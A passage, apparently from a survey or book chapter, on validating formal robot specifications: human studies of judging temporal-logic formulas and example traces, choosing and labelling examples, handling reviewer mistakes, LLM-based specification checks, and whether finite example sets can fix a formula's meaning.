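If people stop at the first winning plan, making them work through several behaviours might help. This is similar to active learning, a teaching method in which students learn by doing a task instead of only reading or listening. Hurley, Paleja, Siu and colleagues (2024) tested active learning in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*.

Their 55 participants saw a simpler game, in which one blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of the red players, who again stood still. Each participant judged ten specifications, each with its own map, as "valid" or "invalid", so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The specifications used words such as "always" and "eventually" in place of logical symbols, but they were longer than in the first experiment, at 43 to 97 symbols.

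One group read each specification and answered. A second group first had to draw trajectories on the map. They needed three trajectories that satisfied the specification and won to answer "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost to answer "invalid". Nobody told them whether their trajectories satisfied the specification. The third group had the same task, but a program rejected any trajectory that broke the specification. After three failed attempts in a row, people in this group could give up on a question and guess, which counted as a wrong answer.

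| Group | People | Stopped making an effort | Average time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | 17 | 4 | 20 minutes | 62% |
| Drew trajectories | 18 | 3 | 36 minutes | 66% |
| Drew trajectories, program checked them | 16 | 1 | 40 minutes | 67% |

All three groups did better than chance, and the differences in accuracy between them were not significant. Drawing trajectories roughly doubled the time people spent. The times and accuracies leave out the eight people who stopped making an effort, and the table leaves out four who talked through their answers aloud.

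The groups were small and individual scores varied a lot, so the results are consistent with anything from a small loss to a gain of about 15 percentage points from drawing checked trajectories. Producing examples may therefore still help. But people who produced examples, with a program checking them, still gave the wrong answer about a third of the time, and Hurley and colleagues say that such accuracy would be unacceptable for most real uses of automation.

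Many participants could not reliably produce the examples. In the group without feedback, 34% of the trajectories broke the specification, even though the instructions prohibited this and a satisfying trajectory always existed. Some missed a time limit by one step. Others ignored whole parts of the specification or were too short to mean anything. In the group with feedback, the program rejected 108 of 506 trajectories, about 21%.

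### How satisfying examples can reassure people wrongly

Hurley and colleagues also compared how often right and wrong answers came with trajectories that satisfied the specification. For valid specifications, right answers did so significantly more often. This is partly a matter of logic, because a valid specification allows no losing trajectory. Anyone who wrongly calls it invalid and draws a losing trajectory as evidence must have drawn one that violates the specification.

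For invalid specifications the pattern was reversed, and wrong answers came with trajectories that satisfied the specification more often than correct answers did. This is possible, though not logically necessary, because an invalid specification allows at least one losing trajectory but may also allow many winning ones. A participant could correctly draw three winning trajectories that satisfied the specification and then wrongly conclude that it was valid. Some participants who correctly answered "invalid" did so for a bad reason, having drawn losing trajectories that the specification forbade.

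The same thing could easily happen with the charging robot. When the reviser added the charger clause but lost the requirement to reach the goal, 7 of the 13 allowed traces never reached the goal. A reviewer who has to write down three allowed traces might choose "corridor, charger, goal", "charger, charger, goal" and "charger, goal, goal", which all satisfy the rule and do what the operator wants. A reviewer who drew three of the 13 traces at random would have had only a 7% chance (20 in 286) of missing the fault. But people choose traces by thinking of what the robot is supposed to do, and a faulty rule looks fine on those traces.

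A single checked trajectory that loses proves that a specification is invalid, but the three winning trajectories that the study required are very weak evidence that it is valid. Hurley and colleagues suggest that producing trajectories may have focused people's attention on a small part of what the specification allowed. One participant described a better approach, which was to look for evidence against the specification. The participant imagined a robot that was trying to get caught and, if it could not, looked for a way it could fail to reach the goal in time.

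It isn't clear that the examples caused the errors. The requirement depended on the answer, so some participants may have decided on "valid" first and drawn three winning trajectories only because they had to. In that case, the examples would have failed to correct the mistake but would not have caused it. Participants in the first experiment were significantly less accurate on invalid specifications than on valid ones, but participants in this experiment were not. The safer conclusion is that a person can look at several examples that correctly satisfy a bad specification and still approve it.

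### Examples chosen by a program

One reply is that these participants had to invent their own examples. They had to understand the specification well enough to draw a trajectory that satisfied it, and also think of one that would expose the fault. A solver produces only trajectories that satisfy the specification, so it would eliminate the 34% that broke it. It can also search for unusual trajectories that a person would not think of.

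People would still have to decide whether a given behaviour is acceptable, and neither experiment tested that. In the grid game it would have been trivial, since anyone can see whether the agent reached the goal. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against asking people to predict everything a formula allows, but much weaker evidence against asking them to judge traces that a program has picked. Siu and colleagues recommended showing example executions next to a specification, and having people choose between several specifications instead of approving a single one. PICK does something close to both, and its users did better than people who only read the candidates, though still far from perfectly.

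The reply applies less well to real robots. In the game, a program could find a losing trajectory whenever one existed, because the team had defined winning. For a real robot, the program has to choose examples that are likely to reveal a fault without a definition of what counts as one.

#### Trajectories that barely satisfy the rule

Hurley and colleagues suggest using STL's robustness measure to choose the examples, so that a program could automatically show people a varied set of trajectories that only just satisfy the specification. Robustness is positive if a trajectory satisfies the specification and negative if it breaks it (*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, 2018). Its size is how far the trajectory could change in any direction without changing the verdict.

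Suppose a warehouse robot must always stay at least 0.5 metres from people and must come within 0.3 metres of its charger in the first 60 seconds. If d(t) is the distance to the nearest person at time t and c(t) the distance to the charger, both in metres, the robustness of a trajectory is

ρ = min( min over all t of (d(t) − 0.5), max over t ≤ 60 of (0.3 − c(t)) ).

The first part measures the margin at the robot's closest approach to a person, and the second measures the margin at its closest approach to the charger within the time limit. The outer minimum takes the smaller margin. If the robot never comes closer than 2 metres to anyone and stops exactly at the charger, then ρ = min(1.5, 0.3) = 0.3. If it instead passes someone at 0.52 metres, then ρ = 0.02. The second trajectory barely satisfies the rule, and it gives the reviewer the specific question of whether a robot may drive past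 a person 52 centimetres away.

To find such a trajectory, the program minimises ρ while keeping it at zero or above. A single search may find only one kind of near miss, so the program should repeat the search for each clause. For example, a search on the charger clause might return a trajectory in which the robot stops 29 centimetres from the charger. This counts as reaching the charger, but a person may notice that the robot cannot plug in from there.

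Examples like these are better at revealing a slightly wrong limit than a missing requirement. If the specification for the grid game left out one of the red players, the agent could drive right past that player while satisfying the specification by a wide margin. A robot whose rule no longer requires it to reach the goal can stay at the charger without coming close to breaking the rule.

The measure also fails to detect some near misses in time. In the warehouse example, a robot that reaches the charger in the last second gets the same score as one that arrives after ten seconds, because the formula measures margins only in metres. The program would have to search for late arrivals separately.

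### Later studies

No published experiment appears to have tested whether barely satisfying trajectories help people find bad specifications, or to have repeated the grid game with examples chosen by a solver. In later work from the same laboratory, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI and found that only 128 (0.7%) included any kind of human study. Siu and colleagues had earlier found no human studies in 25 papers that claimed temporal logic was interpretable.

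In *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025) had students interpret LTL formulas with and without explanations written by a language model, then used the classroom findings to improve the explanations. The study concerns how well people understand a formula, which is only half of validation.

In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students with programming experience rated how well machine-written specifications captured what a program was meant to do. They largely agreed that one tool's specifications were good. But the study did not test whether they could spot a wrong specification, and ratings are a poor substitute for such a test. In the experiment by Siu and colleagues, people liked the English format best but were no more accurate with it than with the other formats.

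### Checking specifications without a human judge

If people approve bad specifications so readily, the simplest alternative is to have a language model judge the specifications instead. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) tested this on 405 questions whose answers depended on machine-written specifications. The models identified errors with 64% accuracy and tended to report errors that were not there. This bias is the opposite of the one Siu and colleagues found in people, and it makes models more useful for choosing which specifications a person should review than for making the final decision.

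Other researchers use checks that do not need a judge. One is to accept a specification only if two separately written versions agree, and another is to test it on outputs known to be right or wrong.

#### Agreement between two formal versions

One method is to have a model write the specification many times and keep the most common version. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* shows how this can fail. In one task, a program must return the last position in a list at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Of 30 specifications from the same model, 8 wrongly allowed −1 for every list and only 5 were correct, so this method chose the wrong version. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the correct answer is position 1 (counting from 0), but that version would also accept −1.

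The paper's method tries to prevent the model from repeating its mistakes:

1. The model writes ten draft specifications.
2. A program cuts the drafts into fragments and builds two small formal languages from them. It cuts them in different places, so that a formula has a different structure in each language.
3. The model writes ten specifications in each language.
4. A solver looks for a specification in one language that is equivalent to one in the other, and the method accepts only those.

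The team tested this on two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval+ and the harder LiveCodeBench. The table shows the share of tasks for which each method accepted at least one specification, and the share for which the first drafts included a correct one.

| | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| At least one draft was correct | 39% | 13% |
| Voting accepted a specification | 73% | 49% |
| The two-language method accepted a specification | 30% | 9% |

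Voting accepted specifications for far more tasks than had a correct draft, so it must often have accepted wrong ones. The two-language method was much more selective. Depending on the model and the set of tasks, tests confirmed that 50% to 81% of the specifications it accepted were correct, compared with 28% to 70% for voting. Even in the best case, about a fifth of the accepted specifications were not confirmed as correct.

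Changing the language reduced repeated mistakes but did not eliminate them. When two specifications written in the ordinary way were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time on HumanEval+ and 10.1% of the time on LiveCodeBench. For pairs written in the two special languages, the figures fell to 21.9% and 5.7%. Of the method's 216 failures, 38.9% were wrong specifications it had accepted. In most of these cases, none of the drafts had been correct, and both languages were built from those drafts.

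Using several different models instead of one would not necessarily solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. These were legal questions rather than specifications, but the results show that a majority of models can choose the same plausible wrong answer.

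#### Tests made from faulty programs

The other approach compares a specification with concrete cases. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces COINS, a test framework that checks specifications for 164 short programming tasks. The specification must accept positive cases, which pair an input with its correct output, and reject negative cases, which pair an input with a wrong output.

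Yang and colleagues make negative cases by introducing small faults into a trusted reference program, such as replacing + with − or moving a boundary by one. They run the faulty program, and whenever its output differs from the original's, they keep the input with the wrong output. This gave ten negative cases per task, or 1,640 in total. The tasks also had an average of 756 positive cases each.

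Positive cases reveal when a specification is too strict, and negative cases reveal when it is too loose. In one task, a program had to return the longest string in a list, or the first of them if several tied. A model wrote a specification that looked plausible but became contradictory when two strings tied, so it rejected the correct output for the list "a", "a". A specification that accepts every output, on the other hand, passes all the positive cases and fails on the first negative one.

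Some specifications are logical statements that a computer cannot execute, so COINS has a language model try to prove that the specification accepts the case. A program called a proof assistant then checks every step of the proof. A successful proof is conclusive, but a failed attempt may mean either that the specification rejects the case or that the model could not find the proof. The best model could prove acceptance of all the positive cases for only 50 of 164 specifications, even though human experts had written them.

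The same uncertainty weakens the negative cases. A specification passes if the model does not prove that it accepts a wrong output, so a loose one can pass because the model misjudged it. In the experiments, every machine-written specification that passed the positive cases also passed the negative ones. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the wide range of tests and the simplicity of the programs, which make an overly loose specification unlikely. The check may also have missed some loose specifications. Yang and colleagues say that a specification that passes every test may still be wrong in ways the tests do not cover.

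Having a trusted reference program matters a great deal. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* examined specifications that models wrote for faulty programs. Only about a third to a half of those with correct syntax were right. GPT-5.5 wrote many more specifications with correct syntax than the other two models, but its final share of correct specifications was only slightly higher.

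#### Misreadings that survive both checks

Neither agreement nor testing can detect a misunderstanding that all the parties share. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that people use "positive" to mean either above zero or not below it, depending on the context. If two versions both say x > 0, a solver will prove them equivalent even if the person who asked meant to include zero. If the reference program also excludes zero, the tests will count accepting it as an error.

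The work on contrapuntal languages contains a real example. One task is to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word, but the task description does not cover the case where the search word is empty. When the model wrote specifications in the ordinary way, 13 of the 22 usable ones required the answer "true" in this case, and only 2 belonged to the main group that required "false". All ten specifications in one of the two special languages required "true", while eight of the ten in the other required "false". The disagreement revealed the ambiguity, but the method could not resolve it. The benchmark's reference program returns "true", so tests based on it would have rejected the other reading without anyone noticing the ambiguity.

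The loose reading of "charge first" could go undetected in the same way. If two models both used it, their rules would be equivalent, and a test suite could contain "goal, charger, goal" as a negative case only if someone had already decided that it was wrong. Programmers can often settle such cases with a reference program, but the operator of a robot usually doesn't have one. Yang and colleagues point out that their method can also work without a reference program if the user supplies positive and negative examples, but the user must then decide which behaviours to allow and which to forbid.

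## Which examples people judge correctly

Reviewers who only judge behaviours picked by a program have an easier task than the participants in the grid-game experiments, but they still make mistakes, more on some examples than others. Much of the evidence comes from studies of model finders, programs that return concrete situations satisfying a set of logical constraints. These situations are usually small diagrams rather than robot runs, but the people looking at them also have to work out what a rule means from a few examples.

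### Minimal and maximal examples

Programs that generate examples often return the smallest one they can find, because a small example contains little that is irrelevant. Danas, Nelson and colleagues (2017), in *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output*, tested whether small examples help students on a logic course. The students had used Alloy, a model finder, to describe a program that frees memory once nothing points to it. This method fails when unused pieces of memory point to each other in a circle. The students saw counterexamples from Alloy with such circles and had to write a constraint that banned circles of any size.

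One group saw only minimal counterexamples, which had no unnecessary parts, and the other saw only maximal ones, which had as many parts as the size limit allowed.

| | Minimal | Maximal |
|---|---|---|
| Students who started | 35 | 25 |
| Gave up and went back to Alloy's usual output | 28 | 10 |
| Banned all circles (correct) | 3 | 2 |
| Banned only pieces that point to themselves | 3 | 5 |
| Proposed something irrelevant | 1 | 8 |

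The smallest circle is a piece of memory that points to itself, so the minimal counterexamples drew attention to that special case. The maximal ones also contained longer circles, but the pieces pointing to themselves stood out. Alloy also draws a circle of two pieces as a single line with an arrowhead at each end, which is easy to overlook.

Only 22 students finished, and the study had no group that used Alloy's usual output throughout, so it cannot show that minimal examples are worse than arbitrary ones. But the same mistake could easily happen with robots. The shortest example of a robot that never reaches its goal might show it parked at the charger. Someone who sees only that example might forbid parking there, but the robot could still drive back and forth between the charger and the corridor forever. Showing several different examples of the same fault would make this mistake less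 likely.

Highlighting the part of the rules responsible for an outcome doesn't reliably help. Danas and colleagues showed paid online workers a situation that a set of rules forbade and asked which rule forbade it. For one set of rules, 46% of these workers chose the wrong rule even though the responsible rule was the only one highlighted.

### Adding violating examples

In *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022) tested whether people learn more from several examples at once, and whether they learn more when shown violating examples as well as satisfying ones. They recruited 848 people online and removed those who did not engage with the task, which left about 30 for each version of the experiment. Participants looked at diagrams that followed a hidden set of rules and then judged whether eight new diagrams followed them. Anyone who made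 a mistake could study the examples again and retake the test.

The results are relevant because reviewers also have to work out what a specification allows from the examples they see. However, reviewers already know what they want, whereas participants had to discover the rules.

Seeing satisfying examples three or six at a time, rather than one at a time, made no noticeable difference. Violating examples helped more. The table shows average scores on the first test for two groups that saw twelve labelled examples, one at a time.

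| Hidden rules | All satisfying | Every third one violating |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary creatures that sing to each other while eating | 69% | 77% |
| Imaginary creatures that cook for a family dinner | 69% | 84% |
| A spaceship's route between stations | 72% | 76% |

The difference was statistically significant only for the family dinner. In each of the first two tasks, one person in the all-satisfying group got every question right, compared with eight and nine people in the other group.

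Six students who talked through their answers showed how violating examples can help. They looked at one, guessed which rule it broke, and checked that no satisfying example broke the same rule. Someone who sees only satisfying examples can't easily tell whether a pattern they share is required or a coincidence.

The wording of the rules also made a difference. The singing and family dinner tasks had the same logical structure, with "sings to" replaced by "is the parent of". Among people who saw one satisfying example at a time, the share who answered a test question correctly was up to 40 percentage points lower in the dinner version, though on another question it was 30 points higher. People expect that nobody can be their own ancestor, but have no reason to rule out creatures singing in a circle.

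Some participants also inferred rules from the layout of the diagrams, even though the layout had no meaning. One suggested that the creatures at the bottom could not sing to those at the top. In the singing task, 30 of 224 people inferred rules of this kind. If every clip of a robot happens to show it entering from the left, a reviewer may similarly conclude that the specification requires this.

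People did about as well as guessing on a harder task about a fictional city with homes, workplaces, roads and bicycle paths, even though they saw satisfying and violating examples side by side. The 29 people whose answers the team kept scored 45% on the first test and 55% on the second. They spent around 21 minutes on the examples and tests, compared with 8 in the other tasks. Many real specifications are at least as complicated as the rules for this city.

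### Near misses

A near miss is a violating example that differs very little from a satisfying one, ideally in a single step. Near misses might help because other violating examples can break several requirements at once. The charging robot's intended new rule forbids 58 traces, and 35 of them break at least two of its three requirements (goal, hazard and charger). A reviewer who sees the program reject "hazard, hazard, hazard", which breaks all three, learns almost nothing about any one of them.

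"Corridor, goal, goal" is more useful, especially next to "charger, goal, goal". The two traces differ only in the first step, and the rule forbids the first trace and allows the second, so the missing visit to the charger must be the reason. A reviewer who thinks both should be allowed has found a specific disagreement with the rule.

Dyer and colleagues constructed such examples by breaking one requirement at a time. For a rule made of requirements φ₁ to φₙ, the program looks for an example that satisfies

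φ₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬φᵢ ∧ … ∧ φₙ.

For the charger requirement, this query finds the 13 traces that the revision newly forbids. The program can then pick one as close as possible to an allowed trace. If the requirements are not independent, breaking one may force the robot to break another, in which case the query finds nothing.

Real robots rarely produce traces that differ in just one step, because a robot that turns left instead of right is also in a different place at the next step. If the charger fills the only doorway, "corridor, goal, goal" is impossible. The nearest possible violation of the charger requirement may then be much less similar to an allowed trace, or there may be no possible violation.

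#### Whether near misses helped

In the study by Dyer and colleagues, one group could press a button that turned a violating example into a similar satisfying one while the shared parts of the diagram stayed in place. In the singing task, this group did worse than the group that saw one satisfying example at a time, and significantly worse on the second test, even though the button should have made the reason for the violation obvious. The two groups did about equally well in the dinner task. In the spaceship task, the group with the button scored highest, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

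The students who talked through their answers also tried the city task. On the first test, the two who had the button got seven of the eight questions right, while the other four got four or five. But both students with the button did worse on their second attempt. One of the students without it spent close to an hour on the task and made little progress.

These results fit the idea that a near miss helps when a diagram has so much detail that people don't know where to look. But they don't show that near misses are better than arbitrary violations, because the experiment didn't include any arbitrary violations for comparison. All the violating examples that participants studied were meant to break just one of the rules under test.

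Near misses may also be harder to judge. Danas and colleagues trained workers on rules written in plain English, adding one rule at a time. The violating examples satisfied every rule except the newest one, so they looked nearly right. About 40% of the workers scored below the pass mark, which was 55% for one set of rules and 70% for the other. Some were probably clicking at random for the pay, but people may still most often misjudge the examples that are most informative about a rule.

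### Labelling groups of similar traces

A program can easily produce hundreds of examples, which is more than most people will judge carefully. Ammons, Mandelin and colleagues (2003), in *Debugging Temporal Specifications with Concept Analysis*, describe a tool called Cable that lets people label a whole group of similar traces at once. It works as follows:

1. Take an automaton that accepts all the traces, and record which of its transitions each trace uses.
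2. Group traces that use the same transitions. Each cluster consists of all the traces that share a particular set of transitions.
3. Arrange the clusters so that large ones, whose traces have little in common, contain smaller ones whose traces have more in common.
4. Let the user label a cluster "good" or "bad". If it contains both kinds of trace, the user looks at the smaller clusters inside it.

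In one example, a program can open a file with the command fopen, which it must close with fclose, or open a connection to another program with popen, which it must close with pclose. A faulty specification requires fclose in both cases, so a checking tool reports many traces as violations, some of them wrongly. The user opens the cluster of traces that use popen and finds both correct and incorrect ones. The correct traces also use pclose and form a smaller cluster within it. The rest are wrong because they never close the connection. The user therefore needs only two labels to classify all the traces that use popen, however many there are.

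Using Cable took, on average, less than a third as many decisions as examining every trace. In one case it took 28 instead of 224. Inspecting a trace and labelling it count as separate decisions, so the 224 decisions correspond to 112 different traces.

Fewer decisions did not always save time. In *Strauss*, a doctoral thesis, Ammons (2003) reports timings for 11 specifications, and Cable was faster than examining individual traces for only four of them. For one specification, Cable reduced the number of decisions from 224 to 42 but the time only from 254 seconds to 251. For another, Cable took 148 seconds and examining the traces individually took 31. The user usually judges a cluster of traces by looking at an automaton that summarises it, which can be harder to understand than the traces themselves.

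The timings came from one of the people who built Cable, and the team measured effort but not mistakes. A wrong label on a cluster affects many traces, so errors may be rarer but more serious.

Clustering also depends on the automaton. Suppose the automaton for the charging robot has only one state, with a transition for each place. Then "charger, goal, goal" and "goal, charger, goal" use the same transitions and always end up in the same clusters. The operator wants to allow only the first, so no label for a whole cluster can be right for both. An automaton whose states record whether the robot has charged would separate them, but someone has to know that the order matters before choosing that automaton.

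### Multiple-choice questions

In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) replace labelling with multiple-choice questions. Their tool, Socrates, helps a user choose between many candidate programs, for example ones that edit photos. It looks for a kind of input that the candidates handle differently, sorts the candidates into at most four groups by what they do with it, and describes each group in words. When the user picks a description, Socrates discards the other groups.

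If H is the set of candidates and Hᵢ is the group that fits answer i, then any answer removes at least this share of the candidates:

1 − maxᵢ |Hᵢ| / |H|

Socrates tries to keep this share high and the question simple. With four equal groups, every answer removes three quarters of the candidates.

A question about the charging robot might be, "If the robot starts at the goal, is that acceptable?" The options could be:

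- No, because it has to charge before it is ever at the goal.
- Yes, but only if it then charges and returns to the goal.
- Yes, as long as it avoids the hazard.

For three-step traces, these options correspond to the strict encoding, the SpectRL sequence and the old rule. One answer identifies which of the three is meant, whereas asking whether "goal, charger, goal" is acceptable might leave two possible.

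Barnaby and colleagues compared multiple-choice and labelling questions with 18 computer science students. For labelling questions, the students produced the correct output for a given input, such as a table, or selected the right objects in a photo. They answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and 64.1% of the labelling questions. The gap was smallest for tables (93.8% and 86.7%) and largest for searching photos (92.3% and 57.8%). Overall, the two kinds took about the same time to answer.

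Barnaby and colleagues give examples of the labelling errors in an appendix. One student miscounted the messages in a table, another left out entries that should have been empty, and others missed a partly hidden bicycle in the background of a photo. Accepting or rejecting a trace is much simpler than writing out a table, so the gap would probably be smaller for the reviews described here. But a reviewer could miss a brief event in an animation as easily as a bicycle in a photo.

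Multiple-choice questions also lose some of the advantage of concrete behaviours. Each option describes what should happen in a class of situations, so the user is partly reading a rule again. A language model translates the options from logic into English, and Socrates doesn't verify the translation. Showing an example trace next to each option would let the user check that the option means what it seems to mean.

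### What wrong answers cost

Suppose a person judges each example correctly 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that n answers are all correct is then 0.95ⁿ. For five answers this is 77%, and for 11, the most that ARTEMIS needed for any requirement, it is 57%. To have a 95% chance of getting all 11 right, the person would have to judge each example correctly 99.5% of the time.

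If a program discards every candidate that conflicts with an answer, the user's first wrong answer will eliminate the correct candidate. The user may not notice, because the program can still return a candidate that fits all their answers, including the wrong one.

Socrates has this weakness. It found the right program in all 157 test tasks, but a simulated user answered every question correctly, and the proof that it finds the right program also assumes correct answers. It needed about four to six questions per task. If people answered each question correctly 88.5% of the time, independently, they would get all four questions right 61% of the time and all six right 48% of the time. At 64.1%, the accuracy on the labelling questions, they would get all four right 17% of the time.

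Mistakes matter less when a reviewer is looking for a fault in a single revision, because the same fault usually appears in several traces. The charger revision accidentally dropped "reach the goal" and so newly allowed seven traces, all with this fault. A reviewer who sees three of them and is right 95% of the time has a 1 in 8,000 chance of approving all three. But the same reviewer has a 49% chance of objecting to at least one of the 13 traces that the revision correctly forbids. Those objections waste time, but a second look can correct them.

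The figure of 1 in 8,000 is too optimistic if the mistakes have a common cause. The clips end after three steps, so a reviewer might assume that the robot will go to the goal later. That reviewer would approve all seven faulty traces for the same reason.

### Making mistakes less damaging

#### Repeating questions

One remedy is to ask each question twice, and a third time if the first two answers differ. If each answer is right 95% of the time, the majority is right 99.3% of the time, and the chance of getting all 11 questions right rises from 57% to 92%. This takes about 23 answers on average.

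Repeating a question helps only if the mistakes are independent, and people asked about the same trace twice are likely to make the same mistake twice. Repetition can also do harm when most people misread an example. If only 40% of reviewers judge a trace correctly, a majority of three will be right only 35% of the time. The large differences between the singing and dinner tasks suggest that most people do misread some examples. Asking about a different trace that separates the same candidates is safer than repeating the question.

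#### Requiring more than one conflicting answer

A program can also keep a candidate until two answers conflict with it, as PICK does. The correct specification then survives one mistake, and the chance that it survives 11 answers rises from 57% to 90%. But the program then needs two answers to discard each wrong candidate. If this doubles the number of questions to 22, the chance rises only to 70%.

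A more flexible method gives each candidate a weight and never discards any. After each answer, the program multiplies a candidate's weight by 0.95 if the candidate agrees with the answer and by 0.05 if it doesn't. One wrong answer lowers the correct specification's weight by a factor of 19 relative to candidates that agree with that answer, but later answers can make up for this. The program needs a reasonable estimate of how often people are wrong, and it should stop only when one candidate's weight is much larger than the others.

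#### Allowing "unsure"

An "unsure" option can prevent some mistakes by letting people avoid guessing. Suppose a reviewer is confident about 90% of the examples and judges 99% of those correctly, but only 59% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 95%. If they answer "unsure" whenever they are not confident, and the program replaces those examples, their chance of judging all 11 examples correctly rises from 57% to 90%. They need to look at only about one extra example.

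Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024), in *L*LM*, tested an "unsure" option with a language model in place of a person. A program asked the model whether a robot could visit particular sequences of coloured tiles, and learned a rule from the answers and from demonstrations. The robot had to avoid lava, reach a charger, and dry off before charging if it had been in water. When the model could answer only yes or no, it often wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure but answered anyway. The program learned better rules when the model could also answer "unsure".

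In the same tests, asking only about sequences on which the candidate rules disagreed worked at least as well as using a standard algorithm that also includes other sequences. The team suggests that the standard algorithm's extra questions were often unimportant but still gave the model a chance to answer wrongly. The tests covered one task and an older model, Mixtral-8x7B, so they are weak evidence of how people would use the option.

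People may not know when they are likely to be wrong. The first capture-the-flag experiment found this when people judged whole specifications. Their confidence may be a better guide to accuracy when they judge single behaviours, but a reviewer who confidently misreads an example will not choose "unsure".

Sometimes "unsure" means that the person has not decided what they want. For example, an operator may never have considered a robot that starts at the goal. If two specifications differ only in that case, asking about a different trace does not help to choose between them. The program should keep both specifications and report the trace as an open question for the operator to settle.

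## Whether a finite set of examples can fix a meaning

Even if a reviewer labels every example correctly and the revised specification matches every label, the specification could still be wrong about a trace the reviewer never saw. Most specifications classify infinitely many traces as allowed or forbidden, so it is not obvious that any finite set of examples could be enough.

### Teaching sets

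Learning theorists call a set of examples that is enough a teaching set. A labelled example is a trace marked "allowed" or "forbidden", and a formula fits the example if it gives the same verdict. A set of labelled examples is a teaching set for a formula φ within a class of formulas C if

- φ fits every example in the set, and
- every other formula in C that fits them all is equivalent to φ.

In a review, φ is the revised specification. If some formula in C expresses what the reviewer wants, and the reviewer agrees with φ on every example in a teaching set, then φ is equivalent to that formula.

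The choice of C matters a great deal. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the formula p ∧ X p. If p means "the robot is at the charger", the formula requires the robot to be there for the first two steps. Three examples form a teaching set among formulas built from "and" and "next": the robot is at the charger for both steps (allowed), only for the second (forbidden), or only for the first (forbidden). But if C also includes formulas with "or", and the vocabulary has another proposition, such as "the override switch is on", then the formula "at the charger for the first two steps, or the switch is on at the start" fits all three examples too. The switch is off in all three, so they cannot show whether it matters.

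If C is finite, a teaching set always exists, because one distinguishing trace for each rival formula is enough. Roy and Huang prove that, for a class with N different meanings, their program finds the target with at most N − 1 questions after its initial sample. This guarantee holds only if the program compares its guess with every rival. When the program compared its guess with only the three rivals closest in behaviour, it found the target in 64 of 100 runs. Those three were often the guessed rule written differently, so no trace could distinguish them from the guess, and the program stopped although other rivals remained. With the three most different rivals, it found the target in all 100 runs.

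### "Eventually" and "within n steps"

The class of all LTL formulas is infinite, and there a teaching set may not exist. The simplest case that ten Cate and colleagues give compares F p, "p eventually", with "p within n steps", which means that p holds now or at one of the next n steps:

p ∨ X p ∨ X X p ∨ … ∨ Xⁿ p.

A trace distinguishes "p eventually" from "p within n steps" only if its first n + 1 steps lack p and a later step has it. The shortest such trace has 4 steps for n = 2 and 102 steps for n = 100. If the longest trace in a finite set has L steps, "p within L steps" gives the same verdict as "p eventually" on every trace in the set. Adding a trace of L + 2 steps that reaches p only at the last step would rule out "p within L steps", but not "p within L + 1 steps" or any specification with a larger limit.

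Even if the traces are infinite, a finite set of them cannot rule out every rival to F p ("p eventually holds"). In each trace that satisfies F p, p first holds at some definite step. A rival that requires p to hold by some step later than the latest of these fits every trace in the set.

The charging robot's original rule, "reach the goal, never enter the hazard", has the same problem. If the longest example has 100 steps, the examples also fit "reach the goal, and stay out of the hazard for the first 100 steps". The argument works for any formula in full LTLf. Suppose the longest example has L steps. If the formula allows any longer traces, adding "and the trace has at most L steps" changes its meaning but not which examples it allows. Otherwise, it forbids all longer traces, and adding "or the trace has more than L steps" does the same. So no formula in full LTLf has a finite teaching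 set.

These rivals look contrived, and most are long. In LTL, "within 100 steps" takes a hundred clauses, so a limit on formula size excludes it. But in a language with explicit time limits, such as STL, "within 100 seconds" is about as short as "eventually" and doesn't look contrived.

### Which formulas have teaching sets

Another way to shrink the class is to allow only some of the operators. For finite traces and at least two propositions, ten Cate and colleagues worked out every case. Their list uses one extra operator, XF ("strictly later"), which is like "eventually" but does not count the present step. Every formula in a fragment has a finite teaching set within that fragment exactly when all the fragment's operators appear together in one of these six sets:

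- XF, X, "and", true
- F, "or", true, false
- F, "not", true, false
- F, XF, X, true
- X, "not"
- XF, "not"

These six sets can express little. The second and third can express only finitely many meanings with a given vocabulary, so their teaching sets exist trivially. No set includes "until", and none includes both "and" and "or". The charging robot's rule needs "and", "not" and "until", so it falls outside all six.

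#### A proof that teaching sets exist

The proof for the first set of operators comes from *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Instance Queries* (2022), and ten Cate and colleagues repeat it. Let n be the maximum nesting depth of temporal operators in φ. The first example is a trace of n + 1 steps, labelled "allowed", in which every proposition is true at every step. Each X or XF moves at least one step forward, so a formula that nests them more than n deep needs more steps than this trace has and does not fit the example. The remaining formulas have depth n or less, and they have only finitely many different meanings. The set is completed by adding, for each of these meanings other than that of φ, one trace that distinguishes it from φ.

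A reviewer could not use this set for the charging robot, because the first trace puts the robot in the corridor, the charger, the goal and the hazard at the same time. The proof does not show that realistic traces would be enough to fix the meaning.

#### A proof that they do not

Replacing "strictly later" with "eventually" breaks the argument, because F can be satisfied without moving forward. Take an inspection robot whose lamp and camera must be on together at some step: F(lamp ∧ camera). The rivals have the form

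F(lamp ∧ F(camera ∧ F(lamp ∧ …))),

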